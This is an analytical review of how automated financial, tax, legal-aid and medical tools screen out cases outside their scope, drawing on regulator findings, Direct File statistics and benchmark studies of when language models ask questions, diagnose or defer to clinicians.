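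The client with the card and the house could see the same pop-up message, which would list both of her problems among the things the tool does not cover. ASIC still expects the firm to filter her out if the funds would not be appropriate for her, but a tool that has not asked about debt cannot determine whether they are. The prompt that ASIC recommends for mortgages has a similar weakness. The tool tells the client that it has not considered whether he has a mortgage, asks if he would like advice about repaying it, and filters him out if he answers "yes". This catches people who already want advice about their debt, but someone who has never compared the interest on a loan with the likely return on an investment will answer "no" and carry on.

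The FCA is stricter here. It says firms should understand the type and level of a client's debt, and should not recommend an investment to someone who would do better to repay it. It also objects to firms asking clients whether they have "significant" debt or "sufficient" knowledge, because assessing suitability is the firm's job. A tool can ask how much a client owes and at what interest rate, then apply its own rule, rather than leave the client to judge whether the debts are manageable.

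There is still a good case for limiting the scope, because most financial decisions affect each other and a tool that asked about all of them would need so many questions that many clients would give up. The FCA accepts that a firm advising on ISA funds can do without health information, and without detailed information on pensions or existing investments if it has made the limits clear. A sensible rule is to ask about facts that could make investing the wrong choice and leave out facts that belong to a separate decision. Expensive debt could make investing the wrong choice, so the tool in ASIC's example should ask about it, even if it gives no advice on how to repay it.

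### Checking whether the exits work

The SEC's examiners inspected a range of robo-advisers and published their findings in November 2021, which the law firm Dechert summarises in *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). The examiners sent nearly all the firms a letter listing deficiencies. Some firms' questionnaires relied on only a few data points, which the examiners thought might not be enough for advice in the client's best interest. Many firms did not test whether the advice matched clients' objectives. Some had inadequate procedures for asking later whether a client's circumstances had changed, so a client who had since decided to buy a house might have stayed in the same portfolio.

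InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021) singled out the risk questionnaires as a major concern. However, "nearly all" may include firms whose letters had nothing to do with their questionnaires, because more than half of the firms had problems with their advertising and others fell short on matters such as privacy notices. The findings that Dechert reports concern procedures and disclosures, not how many clients ended up in the wrong portfolio.

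The findings about access to humans matter more for escalation. Some robo-advisers manage many similar accounts under Rule 3a-4, which exempts them from regulation as an investment fund if they treat clients individually. The rule also requires that clients have enough access to advisory staff who know about their account. The examiners found that some firms required a minimum balance for this access, some offered only technical support and general customer service, and some had no advisory staff. Firms without advisory staff could not hand a case to a human adviser even if their software correctly identified the need. Firms do not have to rely on Rule 3a-4, so it doesn't guarantee every American client a human adviser.

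More than half of the firms also limited their liability, in contracts or other documents, in ways that might conflict with their duties to clients. If clients or courts accept these limits, the firms bear less of the loss from wrong advice and have less reason to pay for a human adviser.

Dechert criticises part of the SEC's approach, arguing that existing rules tend to treat the main strengths of automated advice, such as scale and consistency, as a failure to treat clients as individuals. It has a point, because people with the same relevant facts should get the same advice, and human advisers do not always manage that. But the argument holds only if the tool collects the relevant facts. A tool that asks only about age, income and goals would consistently give the client in the worked example the same portfolio as someone with no debts and 20 years to invest.

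ASIC is more likely to scrutinise a service in which every client ends up with advice, which is a simple way to find tools that fail to screen people out. If one applicant in ten should be excluded, the chance that 50 applicants in a row include none of them is about 0.5%. A firm that has advised thousands of people and excluded nobody has therefore almost certainly advised some it should have excluded. Passing this test doesn't show that a firm's filter is good, though, because a firm that excluded a few people at random would also pass.

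Reviewing individual cases provides better evidence. ASIC expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice, using judgement rather than a checklist, and to do this more often after the software changes. The FCA describes a firm that analysed which clients had contacted it with concerns about their investments. A significant proportion were outside its intended market and had come through the same advertising channel, so the firm decided to review its use of that channel. Complaints are a useful place to start, but clients like the one with the card debt may not complain until they need the money, and they may never connect the loss with the advice.

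### Targeted support in the UK

Britain has since introduced *targeted support*, a service that needs much less information about each person. A firm makes a suggestion to people because they belong to a group with common characteristics, without fully assessing each individual. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) sets out the rules, which cover pensions and retail investments. The FCA's board finalised them in February 2026, and the regime began on 6 April. The FCA estimates that the existing markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people.

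For example, a bank might define a group as customers who have kept more than £10,000 in a current account for a year, and suggest that they consider investing some of it. The firm must also list *excluding characteristics*, which are facts that rule out a person who otherwise fits the group. Here, these would naturally include expensive debt and a plan to spend the money soon. The client in the worked example fits the group if her savings are in such an account, but she has both excluding characteristics, so she should not get the suggestion.

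An individual adviser starts with the client and looks for something that suits her, while a firm providing targeted support starts with a suggestion for a group and looks for reasons to withhold it. The firm doesn't ask about facts that are neither part of the group's definition nor on its list of excluding characteristics, so the suggestion can be unsuitable for a client if that list omits something important.

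The main argument for a short list is that every question makes some people give up. Suppose the bank's group has 1,000 members. The suggestion suits 850 of them and is worth £200 to each, but it would cost each of the other 150 an average of £600. At every question, 5% of the people still answering leave. Two well-chosen questions would identify 120 of the 150, and ten questions would identify 145. With these invented figures, the results are:

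| Questions asked | Suited people who get the suggestion | Unsuited people who get it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 150 | £80,000 |
| Two | 767 | 27 | £137,000 |
| Ten | 509 | 3 | £100,000 |

Asking two questions is much better than asking none, but asking ten instead of two protects only 24 more people from a bad suggestion, while 258 others miss out on a good one. Ten questions would be worth asking only if a bad suggestion cost more than about £2,100 on average. An irreversible decision about a pension could easily cost that much, so a firm should probably ask more questions before suggesting one than before suggesting something people can undo cheaply.

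This calculation supports the FCA's approach, but it assigns zero value to the people the firm excludes, and two questions exclude about 108 people. People are often excluded from an investment suggestion because of signs of financial difficulty, such as debt or a lack of emergency savings. Exclusion therefore falls most heavily on vulnerable customers, who may need help more than the people who get the suggestion. The firm may only *signpost* them, which means telling them about another service and leaving them to contact it. Some will not act on it, as happened with users whom NHS 111 online told to call an ambulance.

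Excluding these people leaves them no worse off, since they got no suggestion before April 2026 either, and a wrong suggestion would harm them. This supports the decision to exclude them but gives little guidance on how the firm should treat them afterwards. As with the statin form, a customer who learns only that the suggestion is "not for you" may conclude that nothing needs attention. It would help if the firm told her which fact excluded her and why it matters.

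A proper handover may also be worth its cost. Suppose a session with a debt adviser is worth £500 to each of the 108 excluded people. If 10% of them follow a signpost, the total benefit is £5,400. If the firm booked the session and passed on their details with their consent, and 60% attended, the benefit would be £32,400. A handover would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than an extra £250 per excluded person. But the firm would bear this cost while the customer got the benefit, so firms are unlikely to pay for many handovers unless the rules require them or the customers are valuable in other ways.

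The FCA has published a joint statement with the Financial Ombudsman Service on how they will work together on complaints about targeted support. Complaints will mostly reveal customers who should have been excluded but were not. Someone who loses money after following a suggestion has an obvious reason to complain, but someone who is wrongly excluded, or who never contacts the service the firm pointed them to, may not realise that anything went wrong.

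Six months is too short to judge a suggestion to invest for five years or more, but firms can count exclusions and referrals from the first day. The most useful figures would be how many people each characteristic excluded, how many of them contacted another service, and how many got help there. The number of exclusions alone would be hard to interpret, because it would rise if a firm found more unsuitable cases or if it wrote its exclusions too broadly.

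## Screening for out-of-scope cases in tax filing and legal intake

An investment firm can recommend a portfolio without advising on debt, but a tax return has to be complete. A tool that cannot handle one type of income cannot file a correct return for anyone who has it. Direct File, a free tax-filing website run by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), therefore had to identify people whose returns it could not complete and send them elsewhere, preferably before they had spent much time on the forms.

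### What Direct File covered

Users of Direct File answered questions, and the software prepared and filed their federal income tax return. The IRS piloted the service in 12 states in 2024 and offered it in 25 in 2025. The agency's report on the pilot, IRS (2024), lists what the first version supported. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, lists the additions in *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026).

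| | 2024 pilot | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Wages, unemployment benefits, Social Security, interest up to $1,500 | Interest over $1,500, Alaska's annual dividend to residents, retirement income (from March) |
| Credits | For children, other dependents and low earners | For childcare, marketplace health insurance, retirement saving, and elderly or disabled people |
| Deductions | Standard deduction, student loan interest, teachers' expenses | Health savings accounts |

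Users also had to live in a participating state for the whole year and have no income from another state, so moving between states or working in another state could disqualify them. A parent without custody could not use the service to claim a child as a dependent.

The IRS chose what Direct File would support by considering how many more people each addition would make eligible, how hard it would be to build, how it would affect demand for customer support, and whether it would help people tell if they qualified. The last criterion sometimes worked against eligible users. Direct File supported one tier of railroad retirement benefits, but the IRS did not mention this in public materials because people might confuse that tier with a second one. Some retired railroad workers may have gone elsewhere as a result, but fewer people would have started a return by mistake.

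### Seven steps before logging in

People could use an eligibility checker before creating an account. TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2024) describes the checker's seven steps, which covered the user's state, identity documents, income, deductions, health insurance, credits, and the required account with ID.me, an identity-checking company. The checker was informational, so it worked only if users recognised their own situation in the rules.

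The first question, about the user's state, was easy to answer and ruled out the most people. The IRS estimated that 19 million of the country's 161 million taxpayers were eligible for Direct File in 2024, which Economic Security Project's *Direct File usage and cost levels* puts at about 26% of taxpayers in the participating states. That implies those states had about 73 million taxpayers, so the first question excluded more than half of all taxpayers. The harder questions about tax then had to exclude about three-quarters of the rest. The IRS later lowered its estimate to 15.4 million.

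At several stages, Direct File pointed people to other ways of filing, mainly free ones. It also had a live chat with IRS staff, who could answer basic tax questions about the situations it supported and sent other questions to other IRS channels. A user with an unsupported form therefore got a referral but still had to find another service and complete a return there.

TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) reports that eligibility was the most common reason for a chat during the pilot, at 25% of recorded reasons. Eligibility was still the largest source of support questions in 2025, according to an internal IRS report quoted in Economic Security Project's *Direct File and tax scope*. The IRS found that people easily understood the state rule, but that eligibility based on tax situations was "more complex and uncertain". It also thought that unsupported items discouraged more people than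 they excluded. When an eligible person gives up at the eligibility checker, the result is equivalent to an unneeded escalation, but these cases are hard to count because the person never logs in.

### From 3.3 million starts to 140,803 returns

The IRS published the number of people who reached each stage of the 2024 pilot:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Began the eligibility checker | 3,340,500 | |
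| Completed it | 677,663 | 20% |
| Created or signed in to an account | 423,450 | 62% |
| Started a return | 395,483 | 93% |
| Submitted a return | 161,042 | 41% |
| Had a return accepted | 140,803 | 87% |

The IRS considered these drop-offs normal because only about 12% of taxpayers were eligible. That plausibly explains why four in five people did not finish the checker. It explains less well the 59% who started a return and never submitted it, because the checker was supposed to turn ineligible people away before that point.

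Some of them learned midway that they did not qualify. TIGTA surveyed people who had created an account but not filed, and a common reason they gave was the limited range of supported tax situations. Others found the account hard to set up or preferred software they already knew. TIGTA does not estimate how many people each reason accounted for, but the stage counts put the upper limit at about 262,000, the number who signed in during 2024 and did not submit a return.

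The 2025 season is a rough test of how much Direct File's limited scope mattered. The service supported many more situations that year, and 751,000 people registered, but TIGTA found that 59% of them did not submit a return. The share in 2024 was 62%. If unsupported situations had been the main reason people left, the share should probably have fallen further. But the two groups came from different states, and news reports in February 2025 that the government had scrapped the service may have put some users off. The IRS sent no survey to those who did not finish, because few of them had opted in.

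In October 2025, the Treasury told Congress that the IRS would suspend Direct File, citing low participation, relatively high costs, and burdens compared with other free options. The service closed before anyone could use it to file a return for 2025. The Treasury's *Replacement of Direct File* (2025) argues that Free File, an older programme run with private software companies, covers more people at little cost to the government. Direct File's managers blamed the low participation partly on poor outreach and confusing news coverage.

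### When a disqualifying fact comes out late

An exclusion rule can fail even when it covers the right fact, as the checker's question about health insurance did. Americans who buy insurance through a government marketplace may receive a tax credit in advance. If they do, they must file a form comparing the advance with the credit they were due. The 2024 version of Direct File did not include that form, and the checker told users that Direct File did not support marketplace insurance.

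The first users were IRS employees, but the IRS still rejected some of their returns because the marketplace insurance form was missing. TIGTA warned the IRS in February 2024 that the eligibility checker was unclear. The IRS reworded it in late March, but people with marketplace insurance still got through. Missing insurance forms and mismatched prior-year income details together accounted for 67% of rejected returns in the pilot. Users without the insurance form could not correct their return in Direct File, so they learned that they were ineligible only after finishing it.

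The IRS already had the marketplace's records but compared them with the return only after the user submitted it. In 2025, it added the missing form and used the records to tell users that they had marketplace coverage. The share of rejected submissions fell from 27% to 12%, although a simpler way of signing returns also contributed.

A user whose return is rejected at least learns that something is wrong. The pilot did not support tax credits for education costs either, but the IRS would accept a return that omitted them. TIGTA found 669 people with accepted returns for whom the IRS had also received a tuition statement from a college. From a random sample of 89, it projected that 271 of the 669 had missed out on credits worth $220,184 in total, or about $810 each. Some may have knowingly given up the credit to file for free, but the credit would usually have been worth more than the fee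 they saved.

A checker that asked users whether they wanted to claim an education credit would miss these people if they did not know they could claim it. "Did anyone in your household pay college tuition?" is a better question, because they would know the answer. TIGTA recommended that the IRS notify all 669 people. The IRS did not want to give Direct File users preferential treatment, and agreed only to explore a notice for everyone who might have missed the credit.

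### More questions at the start, or a later surprise

A question belongs in the checker if it saves more time for people the tool can't serve than it takes everyone to answer. Suppose 100,000 people use a tool and each spends 15 seconds on the question, or about 417 hours in total. If 2% have a disqualifying fact and would otherwise find out after half an hour, they would waste 1,000 hours between them. A question that catches 80% of them saves 800 hours, so it is worth asking. If only 0.5% have the fact, the question saves 200 hours and is not worth asking. The break-even point is about 1%.

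Situations that are rare individually can add up to a common problem. Suppose a service doesn't support 20 situations, each affecting a different 0.5% of users. Asking about all of them would take each user five minutes and save an average of 2.4 minutes. Leaving the questions out saves time on average, but one user in ten will then find out late that the service doesn't support their situation. Listing all 20 situations in a single question would take less time than asking about each one, but people who skim the list will miss more of the situations that apply to them.

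The calculation changes when the user loses money instead of time. Only about 0.2% of the pilot's accepted returns missed an education credit, far below the 1% threshold. But the lost credits averaged $1.56 across all accepted returns, so a 15-second question that recovered half the money would be worth about $190 per hour of users' time. TIGTA's estimate is imprecise, but even the low ends of its ranges add up to about $114,000, roughly half the projected total. A tool should therefore ask early about any fact that no later stage will reveal, even if it is rare.

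A record check can avoid much of this trade-off. Direct File could in principle have looked for a tuition statement or marketplace coverage after a user logged in and before it asked the first question about the return. The check would take users no extra time, although some records might not have arrived yet. Users would still have to prove their identity first, which the IRS's identity contractor estimated took five to ten minutes.

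Designers can also reduce what users lose when they discover late that their case is out of scope. Direct File let users in some states transfer their finished federal return to the state's own filing tool, so they did not have to enter everything again. A similar transfer of a half-finished return to another free service would have helped people who reached an unsupported form, because they would have lost little more than the time it took to switch.

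### Legal-aid intake with a language model

Tax forms give a tool like Direct File fairly clear limits on which cases it can handle, but the limits are vaguer for American legal-aid programmes, which offer free help to people on low incomes. Their rules use terms such as the "severity" of a repair problem, and priorities can change from week to week as grants start and end. Applicants may wait on the phone for hours before learning that a programme does not take cases like theirs.

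Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, describe a screening tool for tenants that they piloted with four programmes in Missouri. The tool first uses fixed rules to check the applicant's location and the formal legal requirements. The applicant then describes the problem in their own words, and GPT-4-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, compares the description with the programme's written intake rules. The model either classifies the applicant as qualifying or not qualifying, or generates a follow-up question. An applicant may get up to ten questions before receiving a result.

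To test the model's first response, they had ChatGPT draft tenants' problems, edited them into 16 scenarios, and decided the right response to each under three programmes' rules. This gave 48 cases. They ran eight models on all of them, for 384 results. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 39 of 48 right. Its published rates imply the following breakdown:

| Right response | Accepted | Denied | Asked a question |
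|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (18 cases) | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Deny (25 cases) | 2 | 19 | 4 |
| Ask a question (5 cases) | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Two of the nine apparent errors were the researchers' mistakes. The model's real errors included missing a rule that one programme took deposit disputes only above $300 and failing to connect a support animal with disability discrimination. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the rules. On the same 16 scenarios, GPT-4-turbo was right 15 times under one programme's rules and 11 times under another's.

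Across all eight models, there were 3 wrong denials, 49 wrong acceptances and 83 unneeded questions. Steenhuis and Westermann conclude that even the worst models could be considered safe for screening. The small number of wrong denials is limited evidence of this, because most of the models rarely denied anyone. Together they denied only 88 of the 200 cases they should have denied. GPT-4-turbo's result is better evidence, since it denied three-quarters of the ineligible cases and wrongly denied only one applicant. But the researchers had refined their instructions on that model, which probably gave it an advantage.

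The models were also poor at choosing when to ask a question. The researchers judged a question to be the right response in 40 of the 384 tests. The models asked a question in 25 of those 40, but they also asked 83 unneeded questions, so fewer than one in four of their questions were needed. The 40 tests come from only five cases, so the estimate is rough, and newer models may do better.

A second test covered whole conversations. The researchers played tenants who revealed their problems a little at a time, and a managing attorney at one of the programmes reviewed the 11 transcripts. The attorney rated the overall result correct in 73% of them, but found that in 63% the model had failed to ask follow-up questions that would have improved the intake. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to take the case, whereas the tool only had to establish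 whether the applicant met the minimum requirements.

That limited purpose is the main reason to treat a wrong denial as the worse error. The researchers wrote the model's instructions mainly to avoid turning away people who qualified, and wanted anyone who might qualify to reach a human quickly. Staff can correct a wrong acceptance at the full intake, but they may never hear from someone the tool has discouraged. A wrong acceptance can still waste the applicant's time, since they may wait for hours and then be refused.

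When the tool tells applicants they probably do not qualify, it warns them that the AI can be wrong. It also gives every applicant the programme's website and phone number, so staff make the final decision about anyone who gets in touch, including people with unclear cases. But applicants have to make contact themselves, as users of NHS 111 online do when it refers them to another service. The tests used invented tenants, so they cannot show how many people would call after a denial. The researchers' next steps included connecting the tool to a full online intake. If that connection also passed on applicants' answers, staff could review the denials and call anyone the model had wrongly turned away.

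## Laboratory tests of when language models ask, answer or hand over

The models in Steenhuis and Westermann's legal-aid study often misjudged when to ask a question. Four experiments from July to October 2026 tested newer models in a similar situation, mostly with medical cases. Each replaced the user with a script, a case record or another program, so the researchers knew every fact the model had to find and could see which ones it never asked about. The operator of a real service usually cannot see this.

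### Why the final answer is a poor test

MediQ, a standard set of test cases from 2024, gave a model part of a patient's details and let it ask for more before answering a multiple-choice question. Yang and Wu report that directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

A good score on MediQ does not show that a model asks good questions. Huang and colleagues gave its cases to Qwen3-30B, a fairly small language model, without letting it ask anything. It chose the right option in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the set, when given only the opening details, and in 86% to 91% when given the full details. Perfect questions could therefore have added only 22 to 28 percentage points. A model that scores 70% may have asked good questions and reasoned badly, or it may have asked nothing and guessed well.

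Other benchmarks test whether models abstain when they should. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues removed information from clinical multiple-choice questions for *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026). According to *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), models often remained overconfident on these questions. Yang and Wu add that models with high diagnostic scores did not necessarily abstain when they should have. They also describe *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026), in which Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues found that models often answered even when explicitly offered the option to abstain. The problem seems worse in medicine than elsewhere. In AbstentionBench (2025), which covers many kinds of unanswerable question, models recognised the fewest in the medical part, which was built from MediQ.

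Presacan and colleagues object that such tests focus on unsupported answers and overlook needless refusals. A model that refused everything could do well on them. The tests also allow the model only to answer or abstain, so they cannot show whether it should have asked a question.

### Telling a model to ask first

Hua and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, telling the model to ask questions before it advises. Besides the sore leg, they wrote cases about a 60-year-old man with stomach pain, a 25-year-old with chest pain, and a patient who blames their vomiting on food poisoning. The last patient later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, then stomach pain and odd breathing. These facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can happen when someone with diabetes goes without insulin.

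One model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received every script, message by message. Each model went through each script twice, once with no instructions and once with a short instruction, which made 24 transcripts. The instruction had four steps. The model should first ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, and give no home-care advice before asking them. It should then say plainly whether a risky plan was safe, match its advice to the urgency without sending everyone to an emergency department, and write a short summary for the patient to read to a clinician. The instruction contained no facts about the four cases.

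| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave self-care advice | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions about urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply about vomiting asked about long-term illness or medicines | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrected the patient's unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Transcript contained a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

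Several of the first replies written without the instruction gave advice and asked questions in the same message. The instruction mainly put the questions first, which helps users who stop reading early.

The instruction made the least difference in the chest-pain case. "Chest hurt" sounds alarming, and all three models began with emergency warning signs and questions even without being told to. The instruction made more difference when the opening message sounded harmless, which is when a model is most likely to overlook hidden complexity.

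The models had the relevant medical knowledge. Once the skipped insulin or the swollen calf came up in the script, all three recognised the danger and gave more urgent advice, with or without the instruction. The only unsafe plan that a model failed to correct was one it misread. The man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to drink and sleep, and the model took "drink" to mean water and recommended small sips.

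The increase in summaries from 0 to 10 mostly shows that models will write a summary if asked. Nobody rated whether the summaries were complete or useful. One left a blank for the patient's age, which was not in the script. A summary like this could still spare a nurse from repeating the questions, but the patient has to contact someone and read it out.

### Why the diabetes stayed hidden

In a fixed script, the patient mentions diabetes in the third message whatever the model asks. To test whether the model's questions would bring out such facts, Hua and colleagues ran the vomiting and sore-leg cases another 12 times with a language model playing the patient. This simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked about them, but still brought up its risky plan at a set point. Before that point, it revealed the long car ride in all six sore-leg runs. It revealed the diabetes in one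 of the three uninstructed vomiting runs and in none of the three instructed ones.

The wording of the instruction is a likely explanation. It tells the model to find out the patient's age, where the symptom is, how bad it is, when it started, how it has changed, and the danger signs for that kind of symptom. It does not mention existing illnesses or regular medicines. A model could follow it exactly and ask several sensible questions about vomiting without the patient's insulin use coming up. NHS 111 online similarly asks about one symptom and leaves out known conditions.

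Adding illnesses and medicines to the list would probably fix this case. But in the next case the decisive fact might be a recent operation or a pregnancy, and every addition makes the opening longer. Like a question tree, an instruction that lists kinds of facts can miss whatever its author left out. An instruction that leaves the choice to the model depends on the model raising diabetes while the patient is talking about food poisoning. In a separate example, the consumer version of ChatGPT did ask the vomiting patient about major medical conditions, but only in the third of four questions at the end of a long reply about fluids, bland food and warning signs.

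Models uncovered the diabetes in none of the three runs with the instruction and one of the three without it, which is too few runs to compare the two conditions. Even if instructed models uncovered it half the time, there would be a one in eight chance of missing it in all three runs. The experiment shows that the instruction does not guarantee the right question, but it gives no good reason to think that the instruction makes models worse at finding the diabetes.

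The study also included no patients whose problem was as harmless as it first sounded, so it cannot show how many needless questions or referrals the instruction would cause in a real service, where most patients would be of this kind. The researchers wrote the cases, decided what a safe response would be and reviewed the transcripts themselves, and they did not compare the models with clinicians. They also tested the models without any safeguards that the companies add to their consumer chatbots.

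### How many facts are missing

One good question does not always settle a case. The earlier score, for example, gives one point each for a swollen calf, a long journey and contraception containing oestrogen, and sends anyone with two points to a clinician. If the user has mentioned none of these, she may have to answer all three questions, because a "yes" and a "no" to the first two would leave the third to decide her case.

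These three facts form the smallest sufficient set, as defined earlier, and Huang and colleagues call its size $k$. Here $k = 3$, or $k = 2$ if the user has already mentioned the journey. This is a worst case. If she also has a swollen calf, one question about it brings her to two points, and the tool can stop.

A tool that underestimates $k$ will stop asking questions too early. Suppose it has been told about the journey and treats one more fact as enough to settle the matter. It asks about the calf, is told that it looks normal, and recommends rest. It never asks about the pill, which would have given her the second point.

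Huang and colleagues built a test suite around this idea, MT-InfoSeek, with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The logic puzzles give rules about an imaginary person called Alice, for example that she is smart if she is plain and proud, and the model has to work out whether a statement about her is true. The rules determine exactly which facts the model needs, so nobody has to judge whether it asked a good question.

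In the first test, the models had to state $k$ without asking anything. They wrongly said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases, but they were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

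The models had even more trouble naming the missing facts. When they could choose up to four, no model picked exactly the right set for more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or more than 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts to choose helped only a little.

### Stopping too soon or asking too much

In the next test, the models could ask about one fact at a time and answer at any point. The table shows how often three of them had gathered enough information to solve the puzzle before they answered.

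| | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Right answers at $k=3$ | Asked more than needed at $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 23.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B often answered without enough information, even though the prompt told every model that the facts were insufficient and that it must ask before answering. This is further evidence that telling a model to ask first has limited effect. The reminder did help somewhat, since models gathered enough information in a smaller share of runs without it.

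Both models answered correctly more often than they had enough information to work out the answer, but guessing can explain this because the puzzles have only two possible answers. If Gemini 3 Flash had been right whenever it had enough information and guessed at random otherwise, it would have scored about 70%, slightly above its actual 67.5%.

GPT-5 could seldom say that three facts were missing from a puzzle, but it nearly always found them. A model can do this without knowing the number in advance if it checks after each answer whether it has enough information. GPT-5 usually kept asking after it had enough, averaging 4.7 questions in the puzzles with three missing facts. Extra questions do no harm in a puzzle, but if 5% of users left at each one, a tool that asked 4.7 questions would lose about 21% of them, compared with 14% for a tool that asked three.

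In the puzzles with two or more missing facts, a poor first question did little harm if the second question found a needed fact. For 12 of 14 models, these runs scored within five percentage points of runs whose first question found one. Spreading the same number of questions over more turns also helped in many cases, probably because each answer can show what to ask next. That favours a conversation over a list of questions at the end of a long message.

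The medical problems come from diagnostic pathways in clinical guidelines and textbooks, where the order of the questions matters. For pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order chose the right recommendation less often, even when they eventually gathered every fact.

Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5 on these pathways. When four facts were missing, it chose the right recommendation in 79.3% of cases, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5, and both models asked about 4.7 questions. A model that stops early on logic puzzles may still continue long enough on medical cases, so an operator should test a model on the kind of case it will handle.

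These medical cases are still easier than a real conversation. The model received lists of permitted questions and possible recommendations, whereas the models in Hua and colleagues' study had to identify the possibility of diabetes unprompted. The problems treat every question as equally burdensome, and the model cannot hand a case over. Questions are also enough to solve each problem, whereas the user with the sore leg would still need a scan after questions had established that she needed one.

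### Diagnosing too early or not at all

Psychiatrists usually collect evidence in stages, so researchers can use their notes to test when a model settles on a diagnosis. Presacan and colleagues took 1,048 real notes from a Romanian hospital and divided each into up to five sections, starting with the symptoms on admission. The later sections cover the psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made the diagnosis possible. A third settled disagreements about whether the note was sufficient and what the diagnosis was.

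The benchmark, called Safe-Psych, tested nine models, which read the notes one section at a time. The right action was to ask for more information until the model reached the section that the psychiatrists had identified, and to diagnose from that section on. If the complete note was not enough for a diagnosis, the model should abstain at the end.

When prompted only for a diagnosis, the models made the great majority of their diagnoses prematurely. After the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases where it should have, Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than those made on time, so the models were not just reaching the right conclusion sooner than the psychiatrists.

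A second prompt told the models to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, and otherwise to ask or, at the end, abstain. Premature diagnoses became much less common and more diagnoses came on time. But the models also failed to diagnose many patients whose notes supported a diagnosis. The prompt made them more reluctant to diagnose in general, without making them much better at telling which notes were incomplete.

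The same trade-off appeared when the models saw the whole note at once and could abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists thought had too little information, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B made fewer of these unsupported diagnoses but abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. Two models with medical training did no better. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason improved its diagnoses without fixing its abstentions.

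This trade-off is worse when few notes are insufficient, and the psychiatrists judged only about 9% of them insufficient. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes are insufficient, and a bold model diagnoses 90 of these and never abstains on the other 900, while a cautious model diagnoses only 40 of the 100 but abstains on 540 of the 900. The cautious model makes 50 fewer unsupported diagnoses but 540 more needless abstentions, so it is the better choice only if an unsupported diagnosis does at least about 11 times as much harm as a needless abstention. That may well be true in psychiatry, but a clinic with few psychiatrists could not take on 540 extra patients.

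The real notes and the psychiatrists' labels make this study more realistic than the other three, but the labels are least reliable for insufficient notes, which matter most. The two psychiatrists agreed on whether a note was sufficient in 90.4% of cases, mainly because they both accepted most notes. They agreed that a note was insufficient in only about half of the cases where at least one of them considered it so.

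Safe-Psych gives the model the next section of the note whatever the model asks for, so it measures whether a model waits for more information but not whether it can choose a useful question. A self-serve tool would never see some of these sections, because it cannot examine anyone. More of its cases would therefore stay unresolved, and it would have to hand them over more often than Safe-Psych suggests.

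The notes come from a single hospital, and a language model translated them into English. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, also classified each reply as a diagnosis, a request for information or an abstention. On a sample of 149 replies, it agreed with three human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other.

### Three models, three policies

Yang and Wu tested what models do when asking and deferring are separate options. They took 50 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, a public dataset, and showed the models each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence. In each of the 200 resulting states, the model could decide on a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not reveal how much evidence was hidden. If the model asked, it chose from a list of the questions whose answers were still hidden, and after seeing the answer it had to decide or defer.

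| First action | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

In 137 of the 200 states, at least one model chose a different action from the others. The models also disagreed in 37 of the 50 states with complete evidence, so missing facts cannot be the only reason. All the models had the same definitions of the three actions, but as a first action GPT would have sent 51 of the 200 states to a clinician and Gemini only 3. An operator who replaced one model with the other and changed nothing else could multiply the human advisers' work or nearly eliminate it.

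Some of the difference may arise because Yang and Wu switched off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models at their default settings. The models also had no information about how good the clinician was, although methods for learning to defer take this into account.

Qwen asked for more information in half of the states where the evidence was already complete, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. A real tool that behaved like this would keep questioning users who had already given it every relevant fact.

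### What the third option changed

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two options, decide and abstain, to test whether the extra option helped.

| Final result | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked with nothing left to reveal | – | 25 |

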